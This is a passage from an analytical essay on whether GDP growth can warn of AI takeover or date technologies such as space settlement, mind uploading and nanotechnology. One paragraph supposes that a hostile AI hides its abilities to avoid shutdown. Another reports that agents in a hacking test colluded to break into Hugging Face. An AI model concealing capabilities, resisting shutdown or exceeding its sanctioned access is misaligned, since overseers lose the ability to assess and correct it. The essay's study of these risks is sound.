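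The figures for Spain support his case more than either of them noted. Spain conquered much of the Americas between 1500 and 1700, yet its population grew hardly any faster than in the previous five centuries. Someone in Mexico with perfect statistics on the Spanish economy would have seen little sign of the coming conquest. Population is an imperfect substitute for output, but the comparison suggests that a country could gain decisive power over others without first growing much faster.

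This shows only that such a sequence is possible. A similar acceleration would be much easier to notice now, because modern governments see output figures within weeks or months, while nobody in 1600 had any. Kokotajlo also warns against relying heavily on the analogy, partly because he can't tell what in colonial history would correspond to an AI that its makers fail to control.

### Objections to giving up on GDP

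Any indicator of the point of no return will be imperfect, but statisticians can at least measure GDP. In another version of the essay, Kokotajlo replies that an imprecise definition of what people care about is better than a precise definition of something else, and he is optimistic about finding better proxies than world output. His reply is a stronger objection to defining takeoff by GDP than to monitoring GDP. Governments can follow output figures alongside other evidence at almost no extra cost, provided they don't take ordinary growth as a sign of safety.

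A second objection is that large profits should come before the point of no return, even if large changes in GDP don't. If so, the absence of major commercial uses would be evidence that dangerous AI is not close. Kokotajlo largely agrees, and considers the market value of leading AI companies a significantly better indicator than world output. Investors can react as soon as they expect profits, without waiting for factories to be built or habits to change. But their expectations can be wrong, and if a government kept its best AI secret, investors would not know about it.

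The third objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be dangerous, so it should noticeably speed up growth before the first potential point of no return. Kokotajlo answers that faster growth would require automating an unusually large share of human tasks, perhaps 30%. He thinks that by then AI could plausibly do enough to make at least one route to disaster possible.

The size of the economy supports his answer. Raising growth from 3% to 9% takes extra output worth 6% of the world total in a single year, or about $6 trillion in a $100 trillion economy. No single use of AI is likely to add that much, so many useful applications would have to succeed at the same time, whereas one dangerous application might be enough to make AI a threat. But the 30% figure is only an illustration, and there is no good evidence on which tasks AI would need to master to take control. If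 those tasks are among the last that AI learns, growth could rise well before AI is able to take control.

In a later comment on his own essay, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano was still unconvinced and argued that companies will develop AI products much faster than they developed earlier technologies. They could then deploy each generation of AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found Christiano's examples helpful but didn't change his view much. This disagreement is more specific than the one about chimpanzees, and records of how long companies take to build and sell products with each new model could help settle it.

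### Regulation and concealment

Growth could also stay low because governments restrict the uses of AI that would raise it. Yudkowsky thinks AI might destroy the world before an ordinary person can buy a self-driving car. Carmakers need official approval to put one on the road. On this view, regulation would block much of the intermediate growth that Christiano expects, but it wouldn't stop a hostile AI, which can act without approval, from causing a catastrophe.

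A later forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, argues that this makes Christiano's definition less useful. If rules prevent AI from improving housing or medicine, very capable AI tools could exist for years without making everyone rich, and people would still call the takeoff fast. The post says those years would matter because rules about housing are unlikely to stop researchers from using the same tools to make AI safer. It compares this situation to computers replacing typists, a large change that GDP didn't reveal, and asks which statistics would have shown it.

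As the previous section suggested, governments might relax their restrictions if neighbouring countries grew much faster. In an online discussion of Dourado's essay, one commenter expects this to happen with any AI able to double GDP in four years. But one country has to adopt the technology first, and until it does, the others can't see the growth they are missing. Competition between countries would shorten the delay in adoption, perhaps by a lot, but it couldn't guarantee that growth rises before AI becomes dangerous.

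A capable AI might also hold growth down by hiding its abilities. If a hostile system expected people to shut it down once they saw what it could do, it would have a reason to seem less capable until it was ready to act. The economy would then go without some of the work the system could have done. The summary of the debate treats this, like regulation, as a reason why smooth progress might not look smooth from outside. This scenario is more speculative than the one about regulation, where the obstacles already exist, because it requires an AI that tries to deceive people and can keep doing so under testing.

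### Dangerous capabilities and ordinary growth in 2026

Kokotajlo had heard people argue that anyone who gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2032 should give a similar chance to world growth reaching 8% by 2025. Growth in 2025 was far below that. Someone who accepts this argument should have become more sceptical that transformative AI will arrive early, but the events of 2026 make that conclusion hard to accept without looking at AI directly.

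OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* treated the model, as a precaution, as having "High" cybersecurity capabilities under OpenAI's own safety framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed GPT-6 Astra at the next level, "Critical", which none of the company's earlier models had reached. Between those dates, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, published in August 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined in the attack. National growth stayed within its ordinary range over the same months, as the previous section described.

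This supports part of Kokotajlo's argument. AI developed abilities that its makers considered dangerous while growth was unremarkable, so ordinary growth is poor evidence that AI is harmless. The warnings came from safety tests and an actual attack. They led OpenAI to pause some of its training for two weeks in August. They later led it to shelve the planned release of another model, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

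These responses are also a reason to doubt that a point of no return has passed. OpenAI could still stop training and keep a model off the market, and nobody has shown that people have lost most of their ability to reduce the risk. A model that is dangerous in hackers' hands may be far from able to take control of a country. So 2026 is an example of dangerous capabilities arriving before faster growth, but not of the sequence Kokotajlo expects, in which a point of no return comes before faster growth.

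These events do not refute Christiano either. His test has no result yet, because world output has not doubled in either four years or one. In what appears to be his reply, he suggested watching how large AI revenue becomes before AI is transformative. He considered a slow takeoff very likely if revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, and much less certain if it reached only tens or hundreds of billions. Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined revenue of more than $105 billion a year, according to Reuters (August 2026), in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, and The Business Times (August 2026), in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*.

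That revenue is about a thousandth of world output. Profitable uses of AI have clearly arrived before any known point of no return, but they barely show up in growth figures. If the revenue tripled every year, it would pass $25 trillion in five years, and GDP growth would accelerate well before then. Whether the acceleration would come early enough to be a useful warning depends on how capable the most dangerous systems become over the same five years, which revenue doesn't measure.

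## Why a growth rate does not date a particular technology

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, Denain and Ho (2026) argue that if AI made the economy grow ten times as fast, space settlement or mind uploading would not necessarily arrive in a tenth of the time. Some people would expect them to, and Denain and Ho admit that they have measured AI's technological impact by growth themselves. Both write for Epoch AI's newsletter, but the views are their own.

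They ask whether people would have spread to the stars, or learned to upload their brains, if AI had raised world output a hundredfold. They answer that we may learn little about either from output. When a technology arrives depends on how hard it is to develop, and a nuclear weapon is probably harder to develop than an axe, whoever does the work. Trammell reaches a similar view by considering how GDP is constructed. He thinks that questions about the "speed of the future" need many separate variables, most of them only loosely related to each other or to real GDP.

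### From spending to a date

Real GDP weights goods by spending, so a technology that nobody can buy yet has no weight, however close engineers are to finishing it. Statisticians now count research on it as investment, which is part of GDP, but they mostly value research at what it costs. If two laboratories each spend $1 billion on fusion power in a year, both add the same amount to GDP, even if one solves the central problem and the other learns nothing.

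A technology can advance quickly and then stall without either change showing up in GDP. One reader of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* gives the example of fusion. Physicists judge a fusion experiment by its triple product, which is the fuel's density multiplied by its temperature and by how long the machine holds in its heat. For decades the triple product rose faster than the number of transistors on a chip, yet fusion had produced roughly nothing of value to society. Another reader adds that the rapid rise ended around the early 1990s.

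A growth rate also doesn't show whether people are buying more of the same goods or something new. Even a single invention can affect GDP in different ways. Turner's imagined health drug would add little if it was nearly free from the start. The reader who mentioned fusion thinks a cheap longevity pill might even reduce GDP, because much of the existing health care industry would collapse. The growth rate alone therefore wouldn't show whether such a pill existed.

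When a technology arrives depends on the work that remains, such as discoveries to make, machines to build, trials to run and permits to get. More money or more researchers can speed up some of these steps, but others take a fixed time and limit how much faster the whole project can go. Estimating the date from a growth rate requires assuming that the technology's remaining steps speed up about as much as total output does, and GDP provides no evidence for that assumption.

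### Two economies that grow by 30% a year

Suppose two economies each produce $1,000 billion a year. Of this, $950 billion is houses, cars and other consumer goods, and $50 billion is research on one hard problem, such as a starship engine. Both grow by 30% a year at constant prices. In one, the additional output is all houses and cars, and in the other it is all research on the engine.

| Year | Output of each economy ($ billion) | Engine research in the housing economy | Engine research in the engine economy |
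|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 1,300 | 50 | 350 |
| 2 | 1,690 | 50 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,713 | 50 | 2,763 |
| 8 | 8,157 | 50 | 7,207 |

If the engine takes $20 trillion of research, starting in year 1, the engine economy finishes it during year 8 and the housing economy needs 400 years, even though the two have the same GDP and growth rate in every year until the engine economy finishes. An economy that never grew but spent half its output on the engine would need only 40 years.

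The example overstates the engine economy's progress, because spending seven trillion dollars on research in one year would duplicate a lot of work. If the engine also needed a 15-year test flight, neither economy could shorten it by spending more. If no such engine is physically possible, no amount of research would produce one in either economy.

Detailed national accounts list research separately from houses, so an economist with the full tables could tell these two economies apart. But the tables wouldn't show how close the engineers were to a working engine.

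### Bombs, Moon landings and energy

In a few cases, a government has chosen one difficult technology and funded it. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares three such efforts.

| Programme | Years | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Cost in peak year as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | 1942–46 | $22 billion | 0.4% |
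| Apollo | 1960–73 | $98 billion | 0.4% |
| Federal energy research | 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 0.1% |

The Manhattan Project's first budget was about $148 million, and it eventually spent $2.2 billion in the dollars of the time. Nobody knew whether enriched uranium or plutonium would be easier to produce, so the project built plants for both at the same time. It tested a bomb in July 1945. Most of Congress knew nothing about the project. According to General Leslie Groves, who ran it, even the congressional leaders who in effect gave it unlimited funding in 1944 "remained completely in the dark".

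The US economy grew by about 18% a year between 1941 and 1943, faster than at any time since, and the first atomic bomb was tested soon after, in 1945. The war caused both, but most of the growth came from ships, aircraft and other ordinary war production, and output fell slightly in the year of the test. If the government had spent the bomb's budget on more aircraft instead, growth would have been much the same and the bomb would have come later.

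Apollo is a clearer test, because the programme ended while the economy kept growing. In 1961, Kennedy asked Congress for a Moon landing, and astronauts landed in July 1969. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* reports that spending peaked in 1966, three years before the landing. The last crew landed in December 1972, and NASA's next budget proposal stated that the programme had met its objectives and that "FY 1974 funding is not required." US output has roughly quadrupled since then, but nobody has walked on the Moon again. NASA (2026) plans a test in Earth orbit in 2027 and a landing in 2028.

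US growth slowed from about 5% a year in the Apollo years to under 3% on average since 1972. If the pace of lunar exploration had followed the growth rate, it would have roughly halved, but instead there was a gap of more than half a century.

Funding explains the gap much better. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts Apollo's peak funding at about $42 billion a year in today's money. Artemis, the current Moon programme, has averaged about $6 billion a year since 2017, or about 0.02% of US output. Dreier argues that the early surge of money let Apollo's engineers deal with their many problems as they came up, whereas Artemis received about the same amount each year for most of its existence, whatever problems it had. In an economy of about $30 trillion, matching Apollo's peak would cost only 0.14% of output, roughly a third of the share the country spent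 in 1966. Growth has made Moon landings much more affordable, but the country chose to spend the money on other things.

Directed spending doesn't guarantee a result either. Federal energy research cost about as much as the atomic bomb and Apollo combined, and is generally considered less successful. The Congressional Research Service points out that it was supposed to diversify energy sources, protect the environment and produce technology that private companies would want to buy, and that these aims sometimes conflicted. The bomb and the Moon landing each had one clear goal and one customer, the government, which was willing to pay almost any price. Whether a technology resembles the Moon landing or cheap clean energy depends on the technology and its buyers, so a forecaster would need to know about both.

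### Fast progress in a slow economy, and the reverse

The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022, while US output grew by about 2% a year. The cost fell fastest between late 2007 and late 2011, when new machines that read millions of DNA fragments at once cut it from about $7 million to less than $8,000. Those years included the deepest recession since the 1930s, and US output in 2011 was barely higher than in 2007.

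We would expect this, because GDP growth weights each good by its share of spending. If sequencing had been 0.03% of all spending, doubling the number of genomes every year would have added only 0.03 percentage points to growth. The order of discoveries mattered much more. Another reader of *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* notes that the first human genome came about half a century after the discovery of DNA's structure, and that the project that produced it trained many of the people who then made sequencing cheap.

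AI developed during a period of disappointing growth. According to AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends*, growth over the last half-century has been far below what the long-run trend would suggest. Computers kept improving during this slowdown, from which Kokotajlo has heard people conclude that transformative AI is very unlikely. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth guesses that the price of a transistor has fallen by a factor of about a trillion since 1960, and those transistors made today's AI possible.

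China's economy grew by more than 9% a year for four decades after 1978, which multiplied its output more than thirtyfold. An economy growing at 3% a year would need over 115 years to do the same. Yet China's technology did not end up a century ahead of everyone else's. For most of the period, China was spreading things that other countries already had, such as electricity, cars and mobile phones. Its first crewed spaceflight, in 2003, came 42 years after the Soviet Union's.

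Growth caused by AI could look a lot like China's, even though China was catching up and AI would speed up growth in countries that have nobody to copy. The world as a whole still has a lot of catching up to do. Davidson calculated that if AI let everyone consume as much as today's millionaires, world output could grow by 30% a year for about 18 years. Much of this growth would consist of more copies of existing goods.

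### What growth does help to predict

Growth still matters because research costs money. Rich countries typically spend 2–3% of GDP on research, while the poorest spend well under 1%. China's share rose from less than 1% in the 1990s to more than 2% by 2018, and the country now leads the world in some technologies, including batteries. So a real housing economy would probably raise its research budget above $50 billion as its output multiplied.

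If the economy growing by 30% a year instead kept research on the engine at 5% of output, it would finish the research during year 18. An economy that started at the same size, spent the same share and grew by 3% a year would need 86 years. Under these assumptions, growing ten times as fast cuts the wait to about a fifth. The wait doesn't fall to a tenth because the fast economy isn't much larger than the slow one at first.

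Fast growth can also make enormous projects cheap. The Planetary Society estimates that the whole Apollo program cost $309 billion in 2025 dollars. If a $100 trillion world economy grew by 30% a year for ten years, 0.4% of its output would then pay for another Apollo about every three weeks. A small country or a few rich enthusiasts could fund a project that now requires a determined superpower. This is a very good reason to expect faster growth to bring forward technologies whose main obstacle is cost.

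Growth and invention could also rise together without growth causing the invention, because AI that can do research would drive both, designing better factories as well as better spacecraft. Denain and Ho quote Ajeya Cotra, who expects that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will likely develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology within a year or two of starting to invent new technologies. They find it quite plausible that AI would improve very quickly once it had automated AI research. But they question whether a shortage of very capable workers is the main obstacle to such technologies, and they say almost nobody has tried to work this out.

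Even if these technologies need more research labour, that labour has to be directed to them. Companies will tend to use AI researchers on products they can sell soon, and governments will tend to use them on whatever they consider urgent. If AI makes total research ten times as large but the share devoted to starships falls to a tenth of what it was, starships get no more research than before. The share of US output spent on reaching the Moon fell by far more than growth could make up for, so such a fall is realistic.

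This reply gets weaker as research increases. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in a decade. Starships could then lose 99.9% of their share of research effort and still get ten thousand times as much as before. With that much growth, neglect will probably not hold back many technologies for long. The remaining limits would be steps that take a fixed time, shortages of equipment and materials, and the laws of physics. These limits differ greatly from one technology to another.

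Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that industry will speed up later than AI research, and more slowly. Developers can run millions of copies of a new AI system as soon as it is trained, whereas building millions of robots would take years even with a perfect design. An invention that needs mostly thought could therefore arrive before growth picks up, while one that needs new factories might arrive long after. The essay describes three stages of industrial growth, in which AI first directs human workers, then runs fully automated robot factories, and finally builds things with nanotechnology. If that order is right, very fast growth could begin well before nanotechnology exists.

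A rough calculation shows how much of the correlation might survive. The time needed to develop a technology is approximately

time = research needed / (output × share of output spent on it)

For example, a forecaster might be uncertain about output by a factor of 10, about the share by a factor of 100, and about the research needed by a factor of 1,000. If these are standard deviations on a logarithmic scale and the three quantities are independent, the correlation between output and time has a strength of

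1 / √(1² + 2² + 3²) ≈ 0.27

Learning the exact path of output would then remove only about 7% of the forecaster's uncertainty, measured as variance. The correlation would be stronger if AI raised both output and the share spent on research, and weaker if AI diverted research to consumer goods. The three factors are guesses, but it seems realistic that the difficulty of a technology nobody has studied closely is much more uncertain than the size of the economy.

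If engineers could reduce the uncertainty to a factor of 10 for both the share and the research needed, the correlation would rise to 0.58, and knowing output would remove a third of the remaining variance. Growth is therefore a much more useful guide once someone has worked out what a technology requires. Denain and Ho propose doing this separately for each important technology, by defining it concretely, stating what AI can do, and estimating how long that AI would take to develop it.

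## What space settlement, mind uploading and nanotechnology each depend on

Space settlement, mind uploading and nanotechnology face obstacles that have little in common, though people often mention them together as things that superhuman AI would soon deliver. Space settlement needs an enormous amount of hardware. Uploading requires knowledge about living brains that nobody has yet, and it is unclear whether the most ambitious kind of nanotechnology can work at all.

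### Settling another world

A settlement, unlike a base, could survive if ships from Earth stopped coming. People have lived on the International Space Station since 2000, but without deliveries of food and spare parts they would soon have to leave. A settlement needs cheap transport, a life-support system that recycles nearly all its air, water and nutrients, and an industry that turns local materials into most of what people use.

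Transport is the easiest of these to measure. The table gives the cost of putting a kilogram into low orbit around the Earth.

| Launcher | Cost per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Space Shuttle | $54,500 |
| Historical average, according to SpaceX | $18,500 |
| Falcon 9 | $2,700 |
| Falcon Heavy | $1,400 |
| Starship (target) | $185 or less |

The Shuttle figure comes from *The Recent Large Reduction in Space Launch Cost* (Jones, 2018). SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, gave investors the next three figures before it went public in June 2026, according to *SpaceX forecasts plummeting launch costs* (Forrester, 2026). It also promised that Starship, a giant rocket whose two stages should both be reusable, would cut the cost by 99%. *Breaking down the orbital launch market* (Contrary Research) calculates that a 99% cut from the historical average would bring the cost to about $185.

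The Next Web's *SpaceX has spent more than $15 billion on Starship* reports an even lower target of $10 to $100 per kilogram, which assumes that a ship costing about $90 million can fly 100 times. The target depends almost entirely on reuse. If each flight carries 100 tonnes, building the ship adds $9 per kilogram over 100 flights, $90 over ten and $900 if it flies only once. These figures exclude fuel, repairs and the booster.

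Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026, on its fourteenth test flight, with one of the upper stage's six engines out, as Foust (2026) reports in *Starship (finally) reaches orbit*. On the next flight, in November, SpaceX caught the returning upper stage with the arms of its launch tower. Greenwood (2026) reports in *What Elon Musk's SpaceX Starship Catch Means for Moon Missions* that the booster was lost and that the catch didn't prove the ship could fly again. SpaceX also hasn't yet transferred fuel between ships in orbit, which Starship has to do before it can go to the Moon or Mars.

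AI could help design better engines and heat shields, but a high launch rate also needs a lot of ordinary industry. One launch takes 244 tanker trucks of natural gas and about a million gallons of water, according to The Telegraph India's *SpaceX invests over $15 billion in Starship in push for airline-like rocketry*. Musk wants thousands of launches a year. At ten a day, a launch site would need 2,440 truckloads of gas every day, or pipelines and gas plants to replace the trucks.

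Launch costs haven't followed economic growth. The University of Cambridge's *Space cargo costs set to plummet* describes a study by Terzi and Nicoli, who found that costs fell more than two and a half times as fast after 1989 as before. World output grew more slowly after 1989 than in the three decades before. Terzi and Nicoli credit the faster fall in costs to private companies and international cooperation.

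Life support has advanced much less than rockets. In NASA tests between 1995 and 1997, a wheat crop supplied one person's oxygen for 15 days, according to *Biologically-Based and Physiochemical Life Support and In Situ Resource Utilization*. Chinese researchers later kept three people in a sealed habitat called Lunar Palace for 105 days. *Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space* reports that the habitat's 69 square metres of crops could absorb all the carbon dioxide breathed out by one man and two women, but not by three men. The system therefore had very little margin. In a longer test, described in *Microbiomes of air dust collected during the ground-based closed bioregenerative life support*, two groups of four took turns living there for a total of 370 days.

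The largest attempt was Biosphere 2, a sealed glass complex in Arizona where eight people lived from 1991 to 1993. *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* gives its area as 12,700 square metres and its average electricity supply as 700 kilowatts, or nearly 90 per person, on top of sunlight. Oxygen in the air fell from 21% to about 14% over the first sixteen months, and the operators had to pump more in. Soil microbes were using up the oxygen, and the concrete hid the problem by absorbing the carbon dioxide they gave off.

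Better models might have predicted this fault, but many slow faults appear only after a system has run for years, and crops take months to grow no matter how good the design is. Nobody knows whether children can grow up healthy in Martian gravity, which is 38% of Earth's, and finding out would require following children raised in it until they are adults.

Production from local materials has barely begun. Between 2021 and 2023, NASA's MOXIE device on Mars made 122 grams of oxygen from the atmosphere, enough for one person to breathe for a few hours. A settlement would also have to make metal, glass, plastics, fertiliser and eventually its own machines.

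According to LatestLY's *Inside Musk's SpaceX IPO Prospectus*, part of Musk's pay from SpaceX depends on at least a million people living on Mars, although nobody can yet send even one. Suppose each settler needs 100 tonnes of buildings and equipment. Launching all of it into Earth orbit at $185 per kilogram would cost $18.5 trillion, before the cost of getting it to Mars. If the settlers made 98% of it themselves, the launch cost would fall to $370 billion. That is a fiftyfold reduction, compared with the fifteenfold reduction from Falcon 9's price to Starship's target. The last few per cent would be the hardest to make locally, because they include computer chips and medicines.

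The trip to Mars that uses the least fuel takes about eight and a half months, and the planets line up for it only every 26 months. Engineers would therefore have four or five chances per decade to send equipment, see what breaks and send something better. Better engines would shorten the trip, and AI could design much more equipment between departures, but learning from results on Mars would still be slow. The Moon is only three days away, so engineers could improve a lunar settlement much faster.

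The best single indicator of space settlement is how many kilograms of supplies each resident needs from Earth per year, which would approach zero in a true settlement. Launch cost per kilogram is also useful, because multiplying the two gives the yearly freight cost per resident.

### Probes that copy themselves

Machines could spread through space much more easily than people, since they need no air, crops or gravity. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg argue that humanity could probably launch a project to colonise the entire reachable universe. In their plan, robots mine Mercury and turn it into solar collectors that orbit the Sun. Each batch powers the mining for the next, so the work speeds up, and they calculate that the robots would use up the planet in about 31 years. About six hours of the Sun's output would then be enough to launch probes towards every reachable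 galaxy, where the probes would copy themselves.

These calculations make a good case that the project wouldn't run short of energy or materials, but they don't show how to build the machines. *Anders Sandberg on Space Colonization*, an interview by Muehlhauser (2014), quotes the paper's condition that we need "certain technological assumptions, such as improved automation". Automation good enough for a factory to copy itself from raw rock without human help would also transform the economy on Earth.

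Space settlement depends more on physical expansion than mind uploading or nanotechnology does. Once a self-replicating factory exists, the date of the first launch depends mostly on how quickly the factories multiply. Growth at home after launch does not speed up a probe already on its way. At half the speed of light, a probe needs more than eight years to reach the nearest star and about five million years to reach the Andromeda galaxy.

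The astronomer David Kipping has since reduced the question to three numbers, as described in Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026): how often galaxies start producing probes, how fast the probes spread, and when in cosmic history the first ones appear. An economic boom might bring a civilisation's start forward by a thousand years, which is trivial in such a model.

### Copying a mind

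Mind uploading would require a whole brain emulation, which *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) defines as a computer model that matches the brain's internal causes and effects at some chosen level of detail. A model that matches only the brain's outputs is a simulation. The report gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary, which might imitate the writer's style very well but would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that wasn't in the diary. An emulation would have the memory or report that it was missing.

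In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) set out what mind uploading would require. They estimated the computing power needed to emulate a human brain at different levels of detail, and the earliest year when a $1 million computer could supply it if past trends continued.

| What the model has to include | Operations per second | Year |
|---|---|---|
| When neurons fire | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
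| Electrical activity within each neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
| Chemical reactions in cells | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

These years are estimates for the computer alone, not for the scanning or the science. They differ by almost a century because researchers didn't know, and still don't know, how much biological detail an emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues call this a central unresolved question.

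If simple models of neurons are enough to emulate a brain, computing power is no longer the main problem. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse neuron takes 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. At that rate, simulating the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take at most about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, which the largest supercomputers already exceed. Memory is a bigger problem. A single advanced chip can do the calculations for a whole mouse brain but holds only a fraction of the one to two terabytes required, and spreading the model over many chips means moving data between them very quickly.

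To map a brain's wiring, researchers preserve the brain after death, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. They have complete maps of the roundworm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly. The largest detailed map of a mouse brain covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2% of the brain, and includes some 120,000 neurons and 523 million connections. Projects now under way aim for 10 cubic millimetres. A one-cubic-millimetre human sample contains about 16,000 neurons, and researchers have fully checked 104 of them.

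AI software now does most of the tracing, and the latest methods have cut important error rates by a factor of ten or more. The cost per checked neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm map, published in 1986, to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae, a decline of about 12% a year over four decades.

At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse's 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. The true price would probably be higher, since mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled. GDP matters here because a $100 trillion world economy that grew by 30% a year for a decade could then pay for the human map with about 0.6% of its annual output. But if better software and microscopes cut the cost per neuron to one cent, the human map would cost less than $1 billion, and even a stagnant economy could afford it.

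A map of a brain's wiring doesn't show how its cells behave. The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, yet forty years after the first map of them, models can reproduce just some of the worm's behaviours. Most maps don't record which receptors and other molecules are present at each connection, although these help determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Hormones and other chemical signals also change how whole circuits behave, and most models leave them out.

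Researchers can learn about this behaviour by recording from living brains, but no method has captured single electrical impulses in more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. The record in mice is about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain, at a time resolution too coarse to detect many of the impulses. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will record every neuron in a mammal in the foreseeable future, because of physical limits. They want researchers to study small animals completely, learn to predict a cell's behaviour from its structure and molecules, and then apply those rules to larger brains.

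Research by AI could save the most time at this step, because finding the rules is a difficult inference problem and few people work on it. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people are directly pursuing brain emulation, so 500 copies of a capable AI scientist would more than double the field. Progress on uploading could therefore speed up far more than research as a whole if someone chose to direct AI at it.

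Checking the copy would be slower. Researchers have no agreed tests, and a model could predict ordinary brain activity well but still fail when something unusual happened. A good test would stimulate or silence particular neurons, then compare the model's response with the animal's. Even if the model ran a thousand times faster than life, researchers would have to watch an animal for months or years to learn whether the emulation forms habits or forgets things as the original would. The longest brain recordings are still at least a hundred times shorter than the animal's life.

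Scanning a person's brain destroys it, so researchers could not test the original again and would have to compare the copy with recordings and interviews made beforehand. Even a perfect match would not show whether the copy was conscious or was the same person, questions that Zanichelli and colleagues deliberately set aside.

A good indicator of progress toward mind uploading would be the largest animal whose emulation correctly predicts responses to interventions that researchers did not use to build it. Models of the whole fly brain have predicted some neural responses involved in feeding and grooming. This is progress, but it is far from emulating everything a fly does. The cost per checked neuron better measures progress in scanning, though it could fall to a cent without anyone understanding how a neuron works.

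### Building with atomic precision

The engineer Eric Drexler used "nanotechnology" to mean what people now usually call atomically precise manufacturing. Machines the size of large molecules would build objects by putting each atom, or small group of atoms, in a chosen place. If such machines could also build copies of themselves, they might make almost anything cheaply. Companies already use the word for much less ambitious technology, in computer chips, coatings and sunscreen.

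Drexler developed his argument from 1981 and set it out most fully in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*. It starts from living cells, where molecular machines already make precise products. A ribosome, the cell's protein factory, joins molecular building blocks in the order that a gene specifies. Drexler proposed sturdier machines that would work outside water. A tiny arm would hold a reactive molecule by a stiff "handle" and press it against the object under construction, so that a bond formed only where they touched. He calculated strength, friction and the effects of random thermal motion, and concluded that such machines could be fast and make very few errors.

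According to the Foresight Institute's *Nanotech Roadmap 2007 WG Proc* (2007), a machine that builds an object from atoms or molecules would need a place on the object where the next one can bind, a way to deliver the correct one, and a way to keep anything else from reacting there first.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought this could never work. One of his two main objections, "fat fingers", was that a chemical reaction depends on several neighbouring atoms moving together, and there isn't room to control them all with fingers that are themselves made of atoms. The other, "sticky fingers", was that the atom being moved would tend to stick to the fingers instead of going where it should. Drexler replied that his designs had no such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes control reactions without them. Smalley answered that these work in water, which limits what they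 can make, and that no one had shown similar control over chemistry in dry conditions.

I find it hard to see either side as having settled the question.

Drexler's biological examples refute the claim that molecular machines can't control reactions at all, but settling Smalley's point about chemistry without water required an experiment rather than an argument.

Smalley also pointed out how slow a single machine would be. At a billion atoms per second, it would need 19 million years to place the 6 × 10²³ atoms in 12 grams of carbon. Doing this in an hour would take about 170 billion machines, so the machines would have to build each other.

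A US National Research Council committee reviewed the dispute in *A Matter of Size* (2006). It accepted that Drexler's arguments used established science, but found few experiments that tested them. Computer models could show that a structure would be stable but not how to make it, and the tools for making it didn't exist. The committee concluded that the speed, error rates and efficiency of such systems "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and it recommended funding experiments. This still seems the fairest verdict, since it treats the technology as neither proven nor impossible.

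Error rates show why the committee was cautious. Suppose a machine misplaces one part in a thousand and can't correct mistakes. A product with 1,000 parts comes out perfect 37% of the time, but one with 10,000 parts comes out perfect only about once in 22,000 attempts. A gram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²² atoms. Large products therefore need extremely low error rates, ways to find and replace faulty pieces, or designs that tolerate faults, all of which cells have.

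Scientists now have several ways to build precise structures from molecules, each with a serious limitation. With DNA origami, which Paul Rothemund published in 2006, they fold a long strand of DNA into a chosen shape by adding about 200 short strands that pin it in place. They can also design new proteins by computer, for which David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The 2025 prize went to the inventors of metal–organic frameworks, crystals that assemble themselves from metal ions and carbon-based links. DNA and proteins can form complicated shapes, but they are soft and mostly work in water. The frameworks are more rigid, but they repeat the same pattern throughout.

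Scanning probes, very sharp needles that can move single atoms on a surface, come closest to Drexler's arms. According to the National Research Council, Australian researchers had used one by 2004 to place single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in silicon. In 2012, a team made a transistor from one such atom. The method works with hard materials, but it is slow and mostly builds flat patterns, one at a time.

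AI could greatly speed up work on Drexler's machines. It can already design proteins, and it could search through millions of possible tools and reactions before anyone tried one. Experiments could be quick because molecular reactions take a tiny fraction of a second, although preparing a clean surface or a sharp needle can take hours. Nanotechnology might speed up more than space settlement or uploading if the problem is mainly one of design, but if Smalley's objections about chemistry were right, faster research would only confirm them sooner.

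A useful indicator would be the largest three-dimensional object that a machine has built from a computer design with every atom in its intended place, along with how long the build took and the share of attempts that succeeded. Spending on nanotechnology would be a misleading indicator, because most of it goes to chips and materials unrelated to Drexler's proposal.

### The published dates and their conditions

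Cotra forecasts near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology a year or two after a vast population of superhuman AI agents starts work.

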